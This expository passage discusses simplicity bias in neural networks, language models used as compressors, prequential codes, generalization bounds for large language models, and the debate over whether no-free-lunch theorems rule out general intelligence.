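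Another proposal is to learn the reference machine too. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes a learner with a prior over universal priors, which it updates from one problem to the next. A network trained on programs from an unknown machine would ideally do the same, and the idea may suggest ways to learn a better prior from experience. However, the learner is as uncomputable as Solomonoff's, so it does not avoid Sterkenburg's objection to uncomputable methods, and the methods it suggests may prove just as impractical.

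## 2018 to 2026: neural networks as general-purpose learners

Ordinary neural networks may be the best practical test of whether one broad inductive bias can serve many fields, although nobody designed them to imitate the universal prior. Goldblum and colleagues point out that computer vision and language processing once had their own hand-built methods. Networks specialized for each field replaced these, and transformers are now replacing many of those networks.

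People often explain this success with theorems showing that a large enough network can approximate any function. Ebtekar and colleagues object that histograms have the same property. A learner that can fit any labels can fit all the training labels and still get every new case wrong. Networks often have far more parameters than training examples and can fit random labels perfectly, so guarantees based on the VC dimension are useless for them. If they predict new cases well, they must be biased toward some of the functions that fit the training data over others.

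### Which functions a random network computes

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) proposed in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that this bias exists before training, because random parameters tend to produce simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using rules for seven yes-or-no features. Seven features describe 128 possible cases, and a rule answers yes or no in each case, so there are 2^128 rules, or about 3 × 10^38. They set a ten-layer network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which rule it computed each time. They used the share of trials that produced each rule to estimate that rule's weight in the network's prior.

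They measured a rule's complexity by listing its 128 labels in a fixed order and computing a score, based on Lempel–Ziv compression, that is low for repetitive strings. The probability of a rule fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

Part of the reason may be that many parameter settings of a large network compute the same function as one small network. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Gon Buzaglo and coauthors that a disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network can also compute. Short programs have a similar advantage when coin tosses supply a computer's input.

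Earlier studies could not change the strength of the bias, so some other property of networks might have explained their good predictions. Mingard and colleagues found that they could weaken the bias in one type of network by drawing the initial parameters from a wider distribution. They trained two networks, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with 8, on 64 of the 128 cases until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. About 18 quintillion rules fit the training labels, and picking one of these at random does no better than chance. The network with the stronger bias made clearly fewer mistakes on simple targets, but both networks did badly on very complex ones. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks and random picking would tie on average over all possible targets.

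The strength of the bias matters so much because there are many more complex rules than simple ones. The number of rules with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each rule has a weight proportional to 2^(−K), all levels of complexity get about the same total weight, which is nearly what happened in the network with the stronger bias. If the weight is instead proportional to 2^(−0.8K), the total weight of a level grows as 2^(0.2K), so rules of complexity 100 together outweigh rules of complexity 10 by a factor of 2^18, or about 260,000. In the network with the weaker bias, the simplest rules were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average rule, but random parameters nearly always produced complex ones.

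Another test limited the learner to rules below a maximum complexity. When the learner chose at random among the rules that fit the data, its error grew steadily as the maximum rose above the target's complexity. The strongly biased network's error hardly changed. A strong enough preference for simple rules can therefore limit error much as a small class of hypotheses does, without excluding complex rules.

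Training could add its own bias. To check this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the results of training from the prior and the data alone. A rule that is wrong on a share ε of all cases fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples and an error of 10 percent, this is about 0.1 percent. Multiplying these probabilities by the prior predicted well how complex the rules found by training would be. In this small system, training behaved much like a random draw from the prior, restricted to rules that fit the examples.

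For handwritten digits and small photographs, the researchers could only check whether the pattern was similar. Wider initial distributions and more layers made the untrained networks' functions more complex and increased the trained networks' errors on new images. This result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't isolate the bias as the cause. The researchers also expect that training adds useful biases in large models such as GPT-4.

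### Simple by whose measure?

Mingard and colleagues treat their measure as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity and suggest exploring links with Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting and possibly significant, but he doubts that the link with Solomonoff induction adds anything. The experiment shows that a certain kind of network has a prior similar to that of one popular type of compressor. Such a compressor treats the binary digits of π as random. The measure also depends on the order in which the cases are listed.

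Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had tried other measures of complexity, including the entropy of the labels and the number of operations in a simplified logical formula for the rule. Mingard and colleagues report that these give similar results, so the bias is not peculiar to one compressor. But all these measures are computable, so each misses some patterns. Sterkenburg recommends asking which kinds of data the bias suits.

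### Shared structure in different kinds of data

Goldblum and colleagues looked for evidence that real data have the kind of structure such a bias needs. They first compressed collections of Amazon reviews and recorded speech with the standard program bzip2. The compressed files, including the decompression program, came to 393 megabytes and 8.36 gigabytes. When the data were shuffled before compression, the sizes rose to 837 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes, so much of the saving came from the order of the data. Uniformly random data would compress as well as the unshuffled collections with a probability of less than 1 in 10^1,000,000,000, so the uniform average in Wolpert's theorem is a very poor description of these collections.

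The inputs could have structure even if their labels did not, so Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of images and of tables from several fields with two-part codes. The code length included the log loss, the compressed parameters and about 2.5 kilobytes of program code. For most of the data sets, this total was well below the length of a plain list of labels.

They then trained a small image network on tables of data. Such a network assumes that neighboring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The researchers turned each column of a table, such as a fact used to predict whether a flight would be late, into one pixel, so neither assumption held. The network still predicted well. The Occam bound was close to the network's actual error on new cases, which shows that the network had learned a classifier with a short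 description.

To obtain short descriptions, the researchers let training adjust only 250 to 2,000 numbers. A random matrix, fixed in advance, converted these numbers into changes to all the network's parameters, so the code for the classifier had to specify only these numbers. This experiment is good evidence that the image network's bias is broader than its design suggests, but it does not show that the network is the best choice for tables.

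To test language models, Goldblum and colleagues defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest expression for it in a small arithmetic language. The expression (2 + i) × i, for example, generates 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on as i goes up from 0. They measured the probability that versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave to such sequences. On average, the probability fell exponentially with complexity. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences higher probabilities than the much smaller ones did.

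GPT-3 had seen a great deal of text, so the researchers also sampled from GPT-2 networks with random parameters. These networks generated binary sequences of ten symbols, and those that repeated a short block came up exponentially more often than others. Trained GPT-2 networks favored repetition even more strongly. But repetition is a narrow form of simplicity. A network could favor 0101010101 without tending to continue 0, 3, 8, 15 correctly, so the untrained networks provide weaker evidence than GPT-3 does for a broad bias toward simplicity.

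Goldblum and colleagues also reject the conclusion that a person must choose a suitable learner for each problem. Suppose a program picks the best of 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 held-out examples. By the Occam bound, with 99 percent confidence, the chosen model's error on new cases is less than 3.4 percentage points above its test error. The number of candidates matters little because the bound depends on its logarithm. The program and its 100 million models still form a single learner with a fixed but very broad bias.

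### Language models as compressors

Arithmetic coding, which Rissanen helped develop in the 1970s, can turn any forecaster into a compressor. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their forecast probabilities. It keeps the part for the symbol that occurred, divides that part among the possible second symbols, and so on. The final interval's length is the forecast probability of the whole text, and a number inside it identifies the text. The code is at most about two bits longer than the forecaster's total log loss.

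In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used this method to compress one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech. The main models were Llama 2 and Chinchilla, both trained mostly on text. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, and the last column includes the size of the model.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Random data | Text, counting the model |
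|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 | 23.0 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (made for sound) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 107.8 | 89.5 |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 103.2 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 | 14,008.3 |

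(The abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 percent for images and 16.4 percent for speech.)

Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, although it processed only 2,048 bytes at a time and the ordinary compressors could use longer stretches. Its parameters did not change during the test, so it must have adapted to each stretch using the earlier bytes in it. Like every other compressor, it could not compress random data.

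The small transformer, with 3.2 million parameters, compressed Wikipedia well but more than doubled the size of images and speech, because it assigned high probability to text and very little to other data. The transformer architecture alone therefore doesn't make a model a general-purpose compressor. Chinchilla differed from the small transformer in both size and training data, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed to its results.

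Large models compress much worse than LZMA2 once their own size is counted. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while the text it compressed was one gigabyte. Its compressed output is smaller than LZMA2's by 14.7% of the original text's size, so at the same rates it would need to compress about 950 gigabytes of text to offset its own size. Delétang and colleagues found the same trade-off with smaller networks. For each amount of data there was a best size, beyond which extra parameters took more space than they saved.

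### Why long weights need not mean a long code

A two-part code that lists every parameter wastes bits by specifying one setting exactly when many different settings give nearly the same predictions. The prequential code avoids this because the receiver can start from the same initial parameters and compute the trained parameters by repeating the training.

Suppose a text has a billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models predict, and a plain list takes 16 bits per token. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters trains on the text. It needs an average of 8 bits per token for the first 10 million tokens and 3.5 for the rest, reaching 3 by the end.

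- The plain list takes 16 billion bits.
- A two-part code takes 16 billion bits for the parameters and about 3 billion for the text, so it is longer than the plain list.
- The prequential code takes 80 million bits for the first 10 million tokens and 3.465 billion for the rest. That is about 3.5 billion in all, plus a few thousand bytes for the training program.

The network's early mistakes made the code 545 million bits longer than the finished network would have needed, but this is a small fraction of the bits it would take to write out the parameters. Adding parameters lengthens the code only if it slows learning. The drawback is that the receiver has to repeat the entire training run, with exactly the same arithmetic, to decode the message.

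The prior in this code consists of the network design, training method and initial parameters. If the initial parameters come from a previously trained network, that network's training data are also part of the prior.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use the prequential code to measure how much a network learns from additional training. Their measure is

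excess description length = total prequential log loss − n × (average loss of the final network on new examples),

where n is the number of training examples. Yang and colleagues' regret was similar, but it compared the prequential code with the final network's loss on the training data. Using new examples means that memorized labels don't count as learning. If 1,000 yes-or-no labels are coin tosses, a sensible network loses one bit on each, in training and afterward, so the excess is about zero. A network that goes on to memorize the labels may lose more than one bit on new cases, which makes the excess negative. Donoway and colleagues prove that the excess is at least zero on average if no training step is expected to make predictions on new cases worse.

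Researchers want to know whether additional training teaches a model something new or draws out an ability it already has. Suppose two models both start with a loss of 1 bit per label and end at 0.1 bits. The first model's loss stays at 1 bit for ten labels and then drops to 0.1, so over 1,000 labels its excess, the total loss above the final level, is 9 bits. The second improves gradually and averages 0.5 bits, so its excess is 400 bits. Scores taken only before and after training would be the same for both models. In the first model, nearly all the knowledge was already in the initial parameters.

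### Guarantees for language models

The Occam bound requires a codeword for the finished model, so its parameters need to be compressed. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first useful bounds for language models this way. They trained versions of GPT-2 on web pages, but let training adjust only a short list of numbers, which determined the changes to much larger tables of parameters. They then rounded these numbers and compressed them with arithmetic coding.

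The bound also assumes independent examples, but the tokens of a document depend on one another, so Lotfi and colleagues treated whole documents as the examples. The bound requires a loss with an upper limit, which log loss lacks, so they mixed each forecast with a small share of the uniform distribution over all tokens. With about 50,000 possible tokens and a share of 10 percent, the loss on any token is at most about 18.9 bits.

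| Measure | Upper limit for the compressed model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Next token is not the model's first guess | 96.4% | 99.99% |
| Next token is not among its first 10 guesses | 77.9% | 99.98% |
| Next token is not among its first 100 guesses | 58.3% | 99.80% |
| Log loss per token | 12.1 bits | 15.6 bits |

The bounds are only slightly better than chance. The one in the first row guarantees that the model's first guess is right about 3.6 percent of the time. The compressed model also performs much worse than the same network with normal training. It lost 10.5 bits per token on held-out text, compared with 4.35 for the normal network, and the text it generated was often ungrammatical. For the normal network, the bound is 70.8 bits, far worse than guessing, so there is no useful guarantee for the model people would want to use.

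Lotfi and colleagues also report that larger models are more compressible. For networks with 124 million to 849 million parameters, the limit on log loss ranged from 11.95 to 12.12 bits, and the smallest network had the worst limit, whereas older theories predicted much worse guarantees for larger networks. However, the differences are small, and the limit in the third row was slightly worse for all the larger networks, so it is safer to conclude that size did little harm to the guarantees.

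*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead of documents as data points. If each document has 1,000 tokens, there are a thousand times as many data points, and a margin that shrinks with the square root of their number would be about 32 times smaller. The ordinary Occam bound assumes independent data points, so the proof has to allow for the dependence between tokens.

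All these guarantees apply to new text from the same source as the training text, so they would not cover a language model used to compress speech.

### How much of the bias comes from data?

Much of the evidence for broad learning comes from models trained on enormous amounts of text. Chinchilla starts with prior knowledge when it compresses an image, even though its training included few or no images. In Ebtekar and colleagues' terms, its parameters are part of its information vantage point, and an engineer who starts from them already has most of what could be learned from the training text.

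The experiments with random parameters avoid this objection, as do the networks that Cowsik and colleagues trained only on generated programs. But generated programs cannot be the whole explanation either, because, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, fitting any set of training sequences leaves a network's behavior on unseen ones undetermined. If networks trained this way predict natural data well, part of the bias must come from their design and training method. Ebtekar and colleagues call for more research on the bias that networks have before they see any data.

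Researchers also kept the network designs that worked on the problems they cared about, so some knowledge of those problems has probably entered the designs. It may not be much, since the code for a modern image network can be short. Goldblum and colleagues mention a nearly state-of-the-art one that fits in 280 characters. But the code is short only in a programming language with a library of ready-made parts for neural networks.

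Ebtekar and colleagues have a more basic objection to using this success as a justification. They do not deny that real data and networks share a preference for low complexity, but they ask, "low complexity relative to what, and why". Goldblum and colleagues generalize from the data sets people have studied so far to the ones they will study next. By the "meta" no-free-lunch theorem, that generalization requires the kind of inductive bias it is supposed to justify.

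This is a sound objection to any claim that experiments have solved Hume's problem. It has less force against Goldblum and colleagues' main point, that people are wrong to cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that each field needs its own learner. That is a practical claim about the fields people work in, and experiments can support it as they support other scientific claims, all of which also depend on induction.

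### Can intelligence be general?

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet used the same theorems to argue that general intelligence does not exist. If no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems, he reasoned, intelligence must always be specialized for certain kinds of problem. This was one of his reasons for doubting that an AI could rapidly improve itself until it far surpassed humans at everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, replied that a theorem about all possible worlds often has little bearing on the actual one. The real world is full of regularities, and a learner that can use them may do well at a vast range of tasks.

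A forum post, *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, supports Yudkowsky's side with a thought experiment about a system that does original research in every field, as a civilization of scientists would if they thought a thousand times faster and could copy themselves at will. Anyone would call such a system superintelligent, yet its existence would be consistent with the theorem. It would still do no better than chance at predicting an endless series of die rolls, but science and engineering don't consist of such tasks.

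Chollet is right if "general" means better than chance on average over every logically possible problem, since no person or machine can do that. People who discuss general AI usually mean something weaker, such as the ability to learn most of what humans can learn, and Wolpert's theorem does not rule this out. One reader of the forum post suggested a strong opponent who could choose the problems on which a learner does worst. This is a better use of the theorems, because the textbook version proves that such problems exist for every learner, although it doesn't prove that the opponent can find them or bring them about.

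Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two coauthors make a different case for specialization in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They favor AI that adapts to particular tasks and surpasses people at them over AI that aims to be general. A learner with limited time, memory and data can often gain by concentrating on one kind of task, even if all the tasks share some structure, so this case for specialization does not require a uniform average over problems.

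So far, though, designs with less built-in knowledge have often done better. Ebtekar and colleagues cite Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", in which he argued that building human ideas about a subject into AI systems does not work in the long run. In one of his examples, networks that assumed much less replaced hand-designed image features. Since then, methods with even weaker assumptions have largely replaced those networks, and people now use general models for a growing range of tasks.

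A system with a general design can still specialize through further training. In Donoway and colleagues' framework, this requires little new information if the model already has most of the needed ability, and much more if it has to learn something new. How useful specialization is therefore depends on what the general model already knows and how much work there is to do. For one gigabyte of pictures, PNG is the better choice because its program takes up a few kilobytes, while Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes. If the sending and receiving computers already have Chinchilla and can spare the computing time, compressing the pictures with Chinchilla produces a shorter message.
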